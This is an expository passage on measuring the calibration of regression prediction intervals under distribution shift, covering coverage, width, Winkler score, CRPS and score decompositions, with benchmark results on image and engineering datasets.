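Papers often abbreviate coverage as PICP, for prediction interval coverage probability. A calibration error checks all levels instead of one by averaging the gaps on a quantile or interval diagram.

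Coverage means little without interval width, because intervals can cover every outcome by being too wide to be useful. An interval from 0 to 1,000 MPa, for example, contains the strength of every concrete specimen. In one of Lawal and colleagues' extrapolation tests, on ship engines, a Gaussian process covered every outcome with intervals twice as wide as the range of outcomes.

Interval width depends only on the forecast, as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, while calibration also depends on the outcome. An analyst can therefore compute the mean width on new inputs before any outcomes arrive. If the mean width is the same for 180-day concrete as for specimens up to 28 days old, the model has added no uncertainty for extrapolating.

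Coverage and mean width can mislead even when reported together. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a trick that returns an empty interval for a few randomly chosen cases and slightly wider intervals for the rest. To keep 90% coverage with 4% of intervals empty, the others need a nominal level of 93.75%, because 0.96 × 0.9375 = 0.90. On one synthetic dataset, the trick cut the mean width from 22.9 to 22.6 while coverage stayed at 91%. It reduces the mean width only where raising the nominal level barely widens the intervals. With Gaussian errors, it would increase the mean width by 9%.

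### The interval score

The interval score, or Winkler score, combines width and misses. For an interval with nominal level 1 − α,

$$W_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

A lower interval score is better. A case whose observed value falls inside its interval adds only the interval's width to the score. A case outside also adds the distance from the observed value to the nearer end, multiplied by 20 for a 90% interval and by 40 for a 95% interval.

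The interval score is proper, which means that a forecaster who knows the true distribution gets the best expected score by reporting it. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by a small amount d adds d to the width in every case and reduces the penalty by 20d in each case where the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance when 5% of outcomes lie above the upper end, so the best upper end is the true 95% quantile.

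Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, scored 90% intervals from six forecasters on 1,000 simulated cases. As before, the state μ follows N(0,1) and the outcome follows N(μ,1).

| Forecaster | Coverage | Mean width | Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal: N(μ,1) | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
| Unfocused | 89% | 3.68 | 4.56 |
| Climatological: N(0,2) | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
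| Mean-biased: ideal forecast moved up or down by 1 at random | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |
| Mixed: climatological or sign-biased at random | 73% | 3.95 | 10.46 |
| Sign-biased: N(−μ,1) | 56% | 3.29 | 14.55 |

The mean-biased and mixed forecasters have the same coverage, but the mixed one scores much worse because its intervals are wider and its misses are larger.

However, a good Winkler score does not establish reliability. Suppose one model's 90% intervals have width 2 and miss half the outcomes by 1 each. Its mean score is 2 + 0.5 × 20 × 1 = 12. Another model's intervals have width 15 and always contain the outcome, so its mean score is 15. The first model has the better (lower) score despite its 50% coverage. At the 95% level, the same intervals would score 22 and 15, reversing the ranking.

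In Lawal and colleagues' tests under overlapping shift, NGBoost, a tree model that predicts a Gaussian distribution, had the best average Winkler rank of 11 methods, although its 95% intervals covered only 81% of outcomes. Its intervals were narrow enough to offset the score's penalty for misses.

### Log-likelihood, CRPS and point error

For a model that outputs a full distribution, the negative log-likelihood is −log f(y), where f is the predicted density. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

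$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole predictive distribution function F with a step at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

CRPS and the negative log-likelihood are both proper scores, and lower values are better. CRPS is in the units of the outcome and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. The negative log-likelihood is not in those units, but it shifts by a constant when they change. For example, measuring strength in kilopascals instead of megapascals adds 6.9 to the score of every case. Lawal and colleagues therefore report it separately for each dataset.

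The negative log-likelihood grows much faster than CRPS as errors get large. If an error increases from 5σ to 10σ, where σ is the stated standard deviation, the squared term in the negative log-likelihood rises from 12.5 to 50, while CRPS rises from about 4.4σ to 9.4σ. A few extrapolated cases can therefore dominate a mean log-likelihood.

CRPS has the opposite weakness. It is a weighted average of Winkler scores over all levels,

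$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^1 \alpha\,W_\alpha\,d\alpha,$$

so the 50% interval gets ten times the weight of the 95% interval. Faults in the tails, which matter most for safety limits, have little effect on it.

Negative log-likelihood, CRPS and the Winkler score can all improve when predictions become more accurate, even if the uncertainty estimates get worse. Suppose model A's errors have a standard deviation of 2, and it predicts a standard deviation of 2. Model B's errors have a standard deviation of 1, but it predicts 0.6. Model B's 90% intervals cover only 68% of outcomes, yet it has the better negative log-likelihood (1.80 against 2.11), CRPS (0.59 against 1.13) and Winkler score (5.4 against 8.3).

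Sluijterman and colleagues give the real example of Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network. The paper that introduced it reported log-likelihoods equal to or better than its rivals' on all ten benchmark datasets, but the method also had a lower RMSE on nine of them, so the gain may have come from better predictions. Different proper scores can also rank the same models differently, an objection that *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) raises to using them to compare calibration.

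Point error helps separate the two explanations. It is usually measured by RMSE or mean absolute error, neither of which depends on the stated uncertainty.

### Splitting a score into three parts

A mean score also depends on how hard the outcomes are to predict, which can change when the inputs shift. Gneiting and Resin write the mean score as

$$\bar S = \mathrm{MCB} - \mathrm{DSC} + \mathrm{UNC}.$$

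Computing the terms requires two more mean scores. The first is the score of a recalibrated forecast, which replaces each forecast with the distribution of outcomes among the cases given that forecast. The second is the score of a constant forecast, which gives every case the overall distribution of outcomes in the test set.

- Miscalibration (MCB) is the mean score of the original forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones.
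- Discrimination (DSC) is the mean score of the constant forecast minus that of the recalibrated ones. It measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes.
- Uncertainty (UNC) is the mean score of the constant forecast. It depends only on the outcomes, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) describes it as the general difficulty of the problem.

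For squared error, UNC is the variance of the outcomes in the test set.

The climatological forecaster always issues N(0,2), so its discrimination is always zero and its mean CRPS is the sum of the other two terms.

| Distribution of the state | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean CRPS | Miscalibration | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), original | 90% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| N(2,1) | 59% | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
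| N(0,4) | 70% | 1.31 | 0.05 | 1.26 |
| N(0,0.25) | 96% | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

When the state's distribution shifts to N(2,1), miscalibration accounts for the whole increase in the score. When the state's variance rises to 4, nearly all of the increase comes from greater variation in the outcomes. When the variance falls to 0.25, the score improves even though the forecaster is miscalibrated, so an analyst who compared only mean scores would judge that shift harmless or even helpful.

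The ideal forecaster scores 0.56 in all four rows and has no miscalibration. Its discrimination is 0.23 in the first two rows, 0.70 in the third and 0.07 in the last, which exactly offsets the changes in uncertainty.

The relative size of the miscalibration term also depends on the score. In the third row it is only 4% of the CRPS, although coverage has fallen by 20 points. It is 20% of the 90% Winkler score, split the same way, because that score is computed directly from the ends of the interval.

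*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2023) applies the split to rainfall forecasts for four European cities. Scores got worse as forecasts went from one to five days ahead because discrimination fell. The raw output of the weather simulations discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Statistical corrections improved the overall score, and the more flexible ones gave better calibration but lower discrimination.

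On real data, each forecast usually occurs only once, so the recalibrated distributions must be estimated with a model. Arnold and colleagues use isotonic distributional regression, which assumes that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. Allen and colleagues apply the same method to the Winkler score and advise using at least about 500 cases, but there are only 281 old concrete specimens. With too few cases, the model fits chance patterns and the miscalibration term tends to be too large. The method does not work for the log-likelihood, because the fitted distributions are discrete and have no density.

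### One level or the whole curve

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, judge models mainly by the coverage of their 90% intervals. Their benchmark has eight image datasets, with tasks such as estimating the volume of a heart chamber from an ultrasound image. They adjust each model's intervals to cover exactly 90% of validation cases, then measure coverage on cases from shifted distributions.

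They argue that this matches how people use intervals, because a user picks one level and expects that coverage on new data. It is also easier to interpret than a calibration error averaged over all levels, which is not tied to any particular decision. They repeated most of the evaluation at the 80% and 95% levels and found very similar trends.

Coverage can match the nominal value at a single level by accident, as Haußmann and colleagues note, so it helps to check the whole curve. In the earlier example with 80% of points inside the training range, the pooled 90% intervals covered 90.1% of outcomes, but the 50% intervals covered 60%.

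Reducing the curve to one number brings back the problem that Gustafsson and colleagues describe. Suppose one model's forecasts are calibrated for 90% of cases and so far off for the other 10% that their intervals miss the outcome. Its coverage is 0.9 times the nominal level, so its mean absolute gap on the interval diagram is 0.05, and its 95% intervals cover 85.5% of outcomes. A second model has Gaussian errors and states spreads that are 17% too large. Its mean gap is also 0.05, but its 95% intervals cover 97.8% of outcomes, a difference that would matter a great deal to an engineer who relies on those intervals.

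When a model gives a full distribution, there is little reason to choose between the calibration curve and coverage at the level in use, since the curve needs no extra outcomes. The coverage belongs in the text, and the diagram helps show whether its agreement with the nominal level is accidental. Many conformal methods produce an interval at only one level, so only coverage is available unless the analyst rebuilds the intervals at other levels.

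### Reporting choices that change the result

When coverage is averaged over datasets, overcoverage on one can hide undercoverage on another. If 90% intervals cover 100% of the points in one dataset and 80% in another, their mean coverage is 90%, although they are calibrated on neither. In Lawal and colleagues' hardest tests, a conformal method based on a Gaussian process had the highest mean coverage among methods that never abstain, 75%, but its coverage on individual datasets ranged from 32% to 100%. Averaging the absolute gap between actual and nominal coverage on each dataset avoids this cancellation, but only the separate results show where a model fails.

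Repeating an experiment with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on training and on the data split, but it does not add datasets. Lawal and colleagues ran five seeds on each of seven datasets, giving 35 results per method, and warn that their tests across seeds do not show that a drop in coverage generalises to other datasets.

Sluijterman and colleagues show a problem with judging a method from one training set. Suppose the true relation is a straight line through the origin, and an analyst estimates its slope and computes a 95% confidence interval for the line at each input. The true line then lies inside the interval at every input or at none. Calibrated intervals would contain the line everywhere for 95% of training sets and nowhere for the other 5%. Noise in the outcomes weakens this effect for prediction intervals, but under extrapolation, uncertainty about the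 model can be much larger than the noise, so thousands of test points may amount to little more than one trial. Further trials require new training samples, which are easy to draw with simulated data.

To compare datasets with different units, researchers normalise interval width by dividing it by the range of the outcomes. Lawal and colleagues use the range of the full dataset, including the shifted outcomes, and note that this range would be unknown in deployment. If strengths run from 0 to 50 MPa in the training data and from 0 to 100 MPa once old specimens are included, an interval of 20 MPa has a normalised width of 0.4 by the training range and 0.2 by the full range. Using a fixed range makes the in-range and shifted results comparable, and also reporting the width in MPa removes the ambiguity.

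Gustafsson and colleagues report coverage on shifted data, but width and mean absolute error on validation data, which come from the training distribution. A model could widen its intervals tenfold on the shifted images without changing its reported width. Reporting width on both sets would show whether a model achieved its coverage by widening its intervals.

When a method abstains on difficult inputs, its scores may cover only the points it answers. An infinite interval has an infinite Winkler score, so *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) computes the score on finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Gustafsson and colleagues similarly report the prediction rate, the share of inputs that a model answers.

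Comparing coverage is still unfair to methods that give an interval for every input. Suppose model A covers 95% of outcomes near the training data and 65% of those further away, with equal numbers of each, so its overall coverage is 80%. Model B gives the same intervals near the training data but abstains on the distant inputs, so its coverage is 95%. An analyst can avoid the problem by also scoring A on only the inputs where B gives an interval, where the two models are identical.

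Averages over datasets make this worse because they can include different datasets for different methods. Under the hardest shifts, Lawal and colleagues' weighted conformal method has a mean coverage of 88%, but that mean includes only the four of seven datasets where it answered at least some inputs. The means for the other methods include all seven.

Low coverage on shifted data does not by itself show that the shift caused it, so readers also need the in-range result. Under Lawal and colleagues' overlapping shifts, a boosted-tree quantile model and NGBoost both covered 81% of outcomes on average. The quantile model had also covered 81% in range, while NGBoost had covered 88%. A fair comparison uses the same fitted model for both results. Lawal and colleagues train separate models for the overlapping and harder shifts, and pair each model's shifted result with that model's in-range result.

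A report on calibration under shift needs only a few numbers, as long as it gives each one for both in-range and shifted inputs, using the same fitted model, and reports each dataset separately.

| What to state | Question |
|---|---|
| How the shifted inputs differ from the training data, and how many independent cases there are | Which inputs does the result describe, and how precise is it? |
| Coverage at the nominal level in use, with its standard error | Do the intervals contain outcomes as often as they should? |
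| Quantile diagram, or coverage at several levels | Does the agreement hold at other levels, and are predictions too high or too low? |
| Coverage by group of inputs, including the worst group | Where does calibration fail? |
| Mean width in the units of the outcome | Are the intervals narrow enough to use, and do they widen on new inputs? |
| Winkler score or CRPS, split into its three terms if there are enough cases | Which model is better overall, and did the score change because of calibration or because the outcomes became harder to predict? |
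| RMSE or mean absolute error | How far off are the predictions themselves? |
| Abstention rate, and other methods' results on the same answered cases | How many inputs have no usable interval, and is the comparison fair? |

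## What experiments on shifted regression data found

Before Gustafsson and colleagues published their image benchmark in 2023, researchers had studied calibration under realistic shifts mainly in classifiers. In both that benchmark and a later one on engineering data, intervals with correct coverage on familiar inputs often lost it on new ones, and the size of the loss depended more on the shift than on the method.

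### The 2023 image benchmark

The benchmark's eight image datasets each have between 6,592 and 20,614 training images. Two are synthetic, and extra versions of those bring the total to twelve. Five methods return an interval for every image:

- conformal prediction with a constant width;
- a network that predicts two quantiles;
- a network that predicts a Gaussian mean and variance;
- an ensemble of five such Gaussian networks;
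- an ensemble of five networks that each predict a single number, with the spread among them as the uncertainty.

The researchers adjust the intervals to cover exactly 90% of the validation images, so much lower coverage on the test images must come from a difference between the two sets. The table gives the coverage of the 90% intervals on the test images, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | What is new in the test images | Lowest of five methods | Highest | Gaussian ensemble |
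|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts | nothing | 90% | 91% | 90% |
| Cell counts, tails | counts up to 50 and above 150 | 50% | 59% | 59% |
| Cell counts, gap | counts from 51 to 150 | 64% | 71% | 71% |
| Chair angles | nothing | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Chair angles, tails | angles below 15° and above 75° | 61% | 66% | 62% |
| Chair angles, gap | angles from 30° to 60° | 66% | 75% | 73% |
| Wealth from satellite images | other African countries | 82% | 87% | 87% |
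| Heart chamber volume | hearts before contraction, not after | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Brain tumour size | other scans, split at random | 87% | 89% | 87% |
| Skin lesion size | images from Australia, not Austria | 71% | 82% | 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | images from another institution | 55% | 84% | 55% |
| Building area in aerial images | rural Austria, not two US cities | 64% | 81% | 81% |

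None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any real-world dataset. They came closest on the brain scans, where the random split makes the shift small.

The Gaussian ensemble had the highest coverage on the heart, skin and building images but the lowest on the tissue images. On the tissue images, constant-width conformal prediction covered 84% of the true values and the ensemble of plain networks 81%, while the other three methods covered between 55% and 68%. The Gaussian ensemble's intervals were about 12% longer than the conformal ones on the validation images, so narrow intervals on unshifted data do not explain its low coverage. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the result.

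The distance between places was also a poor guide to coverage. The researchers tested the building models on images from Vienna and from Kitsap County in Washington State, thinking these might differ less from the training cities than rural Austria does, but coverage showed no clear trend. The increase in point error from validation to test images was a better guide. Larger increases generally went with worse coverage, though the tissue images were the clear exception.

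### Shifts defined by the range of the outcome

The four synthetic shifts select images by outcome, which is the cell count or the chair's angle. Grouping by outcome is misleading only when the outcome is noisy, and these outcomes have almost no noise because each image shows how many cells it contains or which way the chair faces. The shifts are therefore covariate shifts, and the lost coverage is a fault of the models.

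This design still limits what the coverage figures mean. Half of the cell counts from 1 to 200 lie within the training range, as do two thirds of the chair angles. If the test outcomes are evenly spread and coverage within the range stays at 90%, the in-range images alone contribute 45 points of coverage for cells and 60 for chairs. Subtracting that contribution gives the coverage on the new images:

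| Dataset | Overall coverage | Implied coverage outside the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Cell counts, tails | 50–59% | 10–27% |
| Cell counts, gap | 64–71% | 38–51% |
| Chair angles, tails | 61–66% | 4–18% |
| Chair angles, gap | 66–75% | 18–45% |

Models did badly on inputs that fell in gaps in the training data, and worse on inputs outside its range. Much of this doesn't show in the overall figures because they include so many images similar to the training data.

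Gustafsson and colleagues kept the training counts between 51 and 150 and widened the test range in four steps until it ran from 1 to 200. Coverage fell at each step for all five methods, as it did in a similar experiment that widened the gap in the chair angles. But each step raised both the share of test images outside the training range and their distance from it. Even if coverage were 90% inside the range and zero outside it, overall coverage would fall from 90% to about 71%, 60%, 51% and 45%. The steady decline therefore does not show that calibration worsens gradually with distance. Measuring coverage separately for each band of new counts would show whether it does.

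The models could often detect the unfamiliar synthetic images. One variant of the Gaussian network fits a simple density model to the features the network extracts from the training images, and abstains when a new image looks less typical than 95% of the validation images. On the cell-counting test that included counts outside the training range, it made predictions for 54% of images, and its coverage rose from 54% to 89%. About half of the test images were within the training range, so it must have rejected most of the others.

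The same rule helped much less on real images, where it raised coverage by at most 7 points. On the heart images it rejected 29% of cases, and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. The rejected images were apparently not the ones the model got wrong. Testing only on synthetic shifts would have made the rule look like a solution.

Seligmann and colleagues used the same source of satellite images in their 2023 comparison of Bayesian deep learning methods. The methods predicted wealth in unseen countries about equally well, but those that combine several distinct solutions, such as ensembles, were consistently better calibrated than those that describe the uncertainty around one solution. The ranking of single networks did not carry over to ensembles. Bayes by Backprop was among the best calibrated as a single network, but its ensemble was the worst calibrated of the ensembles. The wealth data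 were the study's only large regression task, so the result is useful but weak early evidence about regression in general.

### Seven engineering datasets at three degrees of shift

Lawal and colleagues (2026) compare 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. They separate training from test data in three ways, each more severe than the last:

- **No shift.** The test cases are a random 30% of the in-range data.
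- **Overlapping shift.** Cases with a high value of one physical variable are more likely to land in the test set, but both sets span the whole range.
- **Hard shift.** The models train on one regime and predict in another that the training data represent poorly or not at all.

Five of the hard shifts are extrapolations, such as predicting old concrete from early tests. The other two are conditional shifts, one to aircraft engines with a new type of fault and one to winter readings from the air-quality sensor. The overlapping shifts on these two datasets are not strictly covariate shifts either, because the researchers selected cases by fault type and by calendar time, which are not model inputs.

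All intervals have a nominal level of 95%. Each model trains on at most 3,000 cases and predicts at most 2,000, and every result is the average of five runs. The researchers chose each method's settings using only in-range training data, as an engineer would have to do before using the model. The last column below shows how much point error (RMSE) grows from in-range cases to the hard shift, as the median over the 11 methods that never abstain.

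| Dataset | Outcome | Cases | Hard shift | Growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | compressive strength | 1,030 | extrapolation | 3.6 times |
| Buildings | heating load | 768 | extrapolation | 5.6 times |
| Power plant | electrical output | 9,568 | extrapolation | 1.4 times |
| Yachts | hull resistance | 308 | extrapolation | 70 times |
| Ships | compressor decay | 11,934 | extrapolation | 14 times |
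| Aircraft engines | remaining life | 45,351 | conditional | 1.4 times |
| Air quality | carbon monoxide | 7,344 | conditional | 2 times |

The next table gives average coverage over the seven datasets. Width is the mean interval width under the hard shift, divided by the range of the outcomes.

| Method | No shift | Overlapping | Worst group, overlapping | Hard | Width, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
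| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Bayesian neural network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 0.15 |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted-tree quantile model | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Quantile neural network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 0.27 |
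| Split conformal, constant width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 0.22 |
| Conformal quantile model | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal (answered cases only) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 0.36 |

Without a shift, the four conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of cases on every dataset, as expected from their guarantee. The neural networks that estimate model uncertainty came close to that coverage, though they have no guarantee.

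Under the overlapping shift, average coverage fell by only a few points for most methods. But every method except the conformal Gaussian process and the weighted conformal method covered 5 to 10 points less in its worst group than on average. For concrete, yachts and ships, the groups are bands of the variable that shifts, so the worst group is usually the one least represented in the training data. A small part of the gap is sampling error. With four age bands of roughly 130 concrete specimens each, a calibrated model's worst band would average about 93% coverage instead of 95%.

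The two exceptions adapt to the shift. The first widens its intervals for inputs far from the training data, and the second reweights its held-out errors or abstains.

Under the hard shift, mean coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give an interval. Nine of them lost 32 to 48 percentage points on average. The other two, both Gaussian process methods, had smaller drops that varied widely between datasets. The conformal Gaussian process's intervals contained the true value for every old concrete specimen but for only 32% of the fast yachts.

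Coverage depended more on the kind of hard shift than on the method. Averaged over the 11 methods, it was 46% on the five extrapolation datasets and 81% on the two conditional ones. The Gaussian process methods did best on average under extrapolation but worst on the winter sensor data, where their coverage was 71% to 72%.

A conditional shift can still be more dangerous in practice, because it is hard to detect from the inputs. Lawal and colleagues followed one set of fitted models month by month after the sensor's training period ended in November 2004. On held-out hours from the training period, coverage was between 93% and 97%. From December to March it was 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process, 77% to 84% for the deep ensemble and 86% to 93% for the conformal quantile model. Coverage dropped when the season changed and stayed low, so a check on the months before the change would have passed.

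Coverage tended to fall more where point error grew more, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two changes across the 77 pairs of method and dataset. Errors well above the validation level on a few new outcomes can therefore be an early sign that the intervals are failing too. But the most accurate methods did not have the best intervals. The three methods with the lowest point error under the hard shift (constant-width conformal prediction, NGBoost and the quantile random forest) covered only 40% to 55% of outcomes.

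No method had the best Winkler score on more than two of the seven datasets, and a test found no consistent differences in score between the methods at any degree of shift. With so few datasets, the test could have missed real differences.

### Limits of the engineering results

Other features of the design also limit how far these results apply. Each dataset has one shift variable and one threshold, which the researchers chose with access to the full dataset. Moving the concrete threshold from 28 to 56 days would give different coverage. In use, several inputs may shift at once, and an engineer may not know in advance which ones. The overlapping shift has a single steepness, so the results cover only three levels of severity.

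Coverage at the 95% level alone also cannot separate biased predictions from understated spreads, as quantile diagrams for the same models would.

Three of the datasets come from simulators and one from towing-tank tests. Only the air-quality data come from a device in use over time. The averages also give equal weight to the yacht data, where errors grew 70-fold, and the power-plant data, where they grew 1.4-fold. The pattern of failures within each dataset is therefore stronger evidence than any average coverage figure.

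### Why the intervals failed

**Tree models predict a constant past their last split on an input.** If a decision tree's last split on age is at 21 days, specimens of the same mix aged 28 and 365 days reach the same leaf, or region of inputs, and get the same prediction and interval. Andonovikj and colleagues note that constant leaf predictions also cannot go beyond the range of the training outcomes.

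Lawal and colleagues trained on buildings with glazing ratios up to 25% and predicted heating load at 40%. For one run, they set every training building to each glazing ratio in turn and averaged the predictions. The quantile random forest and the conformal quantile model both predicted 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40%, the same as at 25%. The observed average was 25.4. Coverage at 40% glazing was between 2% and 4% for all five tree-based methods, and on the fast yachts it was zero.

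Conformal calibration did not help because the in-range errors did not reflect the bias that starts beyond the trees' last split. At 40% glazing, the tree predictions were 2.6 units too low on average.

**Gaussian processes cover by being wide.** The kernel of a Gaussian process sets how fast the correlation ρ between two outcomes falls as the distance between their inputs grows. Take the simplest case, one noise-free observation y₀ and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s. At a new input whose correlation with the observed one is ρ, the forecast has

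$$\text{mean} = \rho\, y_0, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = s\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Far from the training data, ρ approaches 0, the prediction returns to the prior mean, and the standard deviation rises to its maximum, s. The widest possible 95% interval therefore extends 1.96s on each side of the prediction. The model's fit to the training data determines s.

The kernel controls how quickly the interval widens with distance from an observation. The length-scale is the distance over which the correlation fades. At half a length-scale from the observation, the standard deviation is 0.47s with the smooth radial basis function (RBF) kernel and 0.62s with the rougher Matérn-3/2 kernel. The fit estimates s and the length-scales separately for each kernel, so switching kernels can make distant intervals either wider or narrower.

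Lawal and colleagues found that changing a Gaussian process's kernel from RBF to Matérn lowered coverage on the ship data and raised it on the building data. With the RBF kernel, the Gaussian process covered every ship outcome, but its intervals were twice as wide as the outcomes' range. Matérn kernels did better in in-range validation in all five runs. With them, coverage fell to 80%, although the average width was still 1.39 times the range. The conformal Gaussian process's coverage fell from 100% to 54%. On the buildings, the same change of kernel raised coverage from 8% to 48% for the Gaussian process and from 25% to 72% for the conformal version.

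**Deep ensemble intervals were wider where errors were larger, but too narrow overall.** The networks in a deep ensemble tend to extrapolate in straight lines outside the training range, and the interval widens if those lines diverge. Under the hard shift, the ensemble's interval width and absolute error had a median rank correlation of 0.65 across the datasets, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 for the two tree-based quantile models. A constant-width interval cannot rank errors. The ensemble's intervals covered only 60% of outcomes, which would mean errors about 2.3 times as large as predicted if the errors were Gaussian and understated by the same factor everywhere.

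In principle, multiplying the ensemble's widths by a constant could restore coverage without changing their ranking, but choosing the constant requires outcomes from the new regime. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a constant fitted in range would also work there. It may not, since in the atomistic study by Tolloso and colleagues, a correction fitted in range made the models more overconfident at higher energies.

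### What in-range validation predicts

The reversal between ships and buildings is part of a wider failure of model selection. In each run, Lawal and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data for validation and tried several settings for each method, such as different network widths or kernels. They chose the settings with the best average Winkler score on the validation data, then refitted the model on all the training data. The candidates always included the default settings, so the chosen settings could not score worse than the defaults on the validation data.

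A further comparison tested whether larger gains in validation led to larger gains on the test data. It covered eight methods, seven datasets and five runs, or 280 cases for each degree of shift.

| Degree of shift | Rank correlation between validation gain and test gain | Tuned model beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 59% of cases |
| Overlapping | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard | 0.04 | 49% |

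Validation predicted test performance modestly better than chance when the test inputs resembled or overlapped with the training inputs, but no better than chance under the hard shift. The average obscures large changes in both directions. Choosing the kernel by validation made the conformal Gaussian process's Winkler score 419% worse on the ships and 60% better on the buildings.

As with calibration, this is because cases within the range of the data give no evidence for one extrapolation beyond it over another, and weighting the validation errors by the density ratio does not help where that ratio is not finite.

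The main result does not depend on tuning. Mean coverage under the hard shift ranged from 37% to 73% with default settings and from 40% to 75% with tuning. An engineer who expects to extrapolate would learn more from comparing the predictions of several kernels or architectures in the new region than from the validation score of any one of them. Differences between the predictions show how much the forecast depends on the model, though the predictions can agree and still be wrong.

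### Calibrating on whole engines

Coverage can also fail without any shift in the inputs if the held-out data are too similar to the training data. The aircraft dataset contains many successive readings from each engine. Lawal and colleagues normally assigned whole engines to either training or calibration, so the held-out errors came from engines the model had never seen. In a separate experiment, they drew the calibration readings at random, which put readings from the same engine in both sets. They measured coverage on new engines with the same type of fault as the training engines.

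| Method | Coverage, whole engines | Coverage, random readings | Worst band, whole engines | Worst band, random readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, constant width | 96% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Conformal quantile model | 95% | 93% | 85% | 81% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 91% | 91% | 80% |
| Weighted conformal | 95% | 94% | 86% | 81% |

Holding out random readings lowered coverage by up to 6 points overall and up to 12 points in the worst band of remaining life. The intervals were also 10% to 30% narrower, which would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only width. The held-out errors were too small because a model predicts an engine it has partly seen more accurately than a new one. The bands group engines by outcome, which can lower coverage even for good forecasts, but both columns use the same bands, so this does not explain the difference between them.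 With the new type of fault, the constant-width method's coverage fell by a similar amount, from 94% to 88%, but five runs were too few to establish the drop.

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) addresses the same problem in models of how soft tissue responds to load. Each test stretches one specimen step by step and records a curve of stresses, so the points on a curve are strongly related. Bahmani scores each calibration curve by its largest miss at any point, then applies conformal prediction to these scores. In simulations, this widened the intervals more than treating each point as a separate case did.

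Another reason for that extra width is that the method is designed to contain an entire new curve, which is harder than containing most of its points. Treating each curve as one independent observation also leaves little calibration data. One of Bahmani's experiments used eight calibration curves, and with eight scores the highest nominal level that split conformal prediction can guarantee with a finite interval is 8/9, or about 89%. Pooling the points would allow a finite 95% interval, but it would treat related measurements as independent.

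### Where calibration held up

Calibration held up under some milder shifts. It hardly changed on unseen molecules in the study by Tolloso and colleagues. When Lawal and colleagues tested shifts in which the training and test inputs overlapped, the conformal Gaussian process covered 94% of outcomes on average and 90% in its worst group, using the same tuning procedure that failed under extrapolation. In these cases the training data were still informative about most of the new inputs.

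*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) aims to fix a weakness of ordinary Bayesian neural networks, which use the same distribution over the weights for every new input, however unusual the input is. Its method lets the prior distribution over the weights depend on the new input as well. To prepare for unknown shifts, the method trains on many small random samples of the training data, some of which differ from the full dataset by chance.

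In one simulation, the training inputs lay between 0 and 0.5 and the test inputs between 0 and 1. The outcome rose linearly with the input, and its noise also grew. Of the four methods compared, only the paper's own captured how the spread changed. One competitor underestimated the uncertainty at high inputs, and the other two overestimated it. The method's success depended on the true relation continuing outside the training range much as it had behaved inside. A relation that levelled off at 0.5 would have produced the same kind of training data.

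Slavutsky and Blei also tested real data on housing, concrete and wine. They divided each dataset into two clusters of similar inputs, then drew 90% of the training data from the more spread-out cluster and 90% of the test data from the other. Their method had the lowest or a comparable RMSE on all three datasets, but RMSE doesn't measure whether the intervals were calibrated. The shift was also milder than an extrapolation, since the training and test data each included points from both clusters.

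To keep trees from giving constant predictions outside their training data, Andonovikj and colleagues place a Gaussian process in each leaf, which takes over as an input moves away from that leaf's training data. In a synthetic example with a rising trend, the ordinary tree's predictions flattened beyond the data, while the modified tree's kept rising and its intervals widened. They report better calibration under extrapolation than for the same kind of tree with constant leaves. Each Gaussian process still has a kernel fitted to in-range data, so the width of its intervals beyond that range depends on the choice of kernel, which raised coverage on the buildings and lowered it on the ships.
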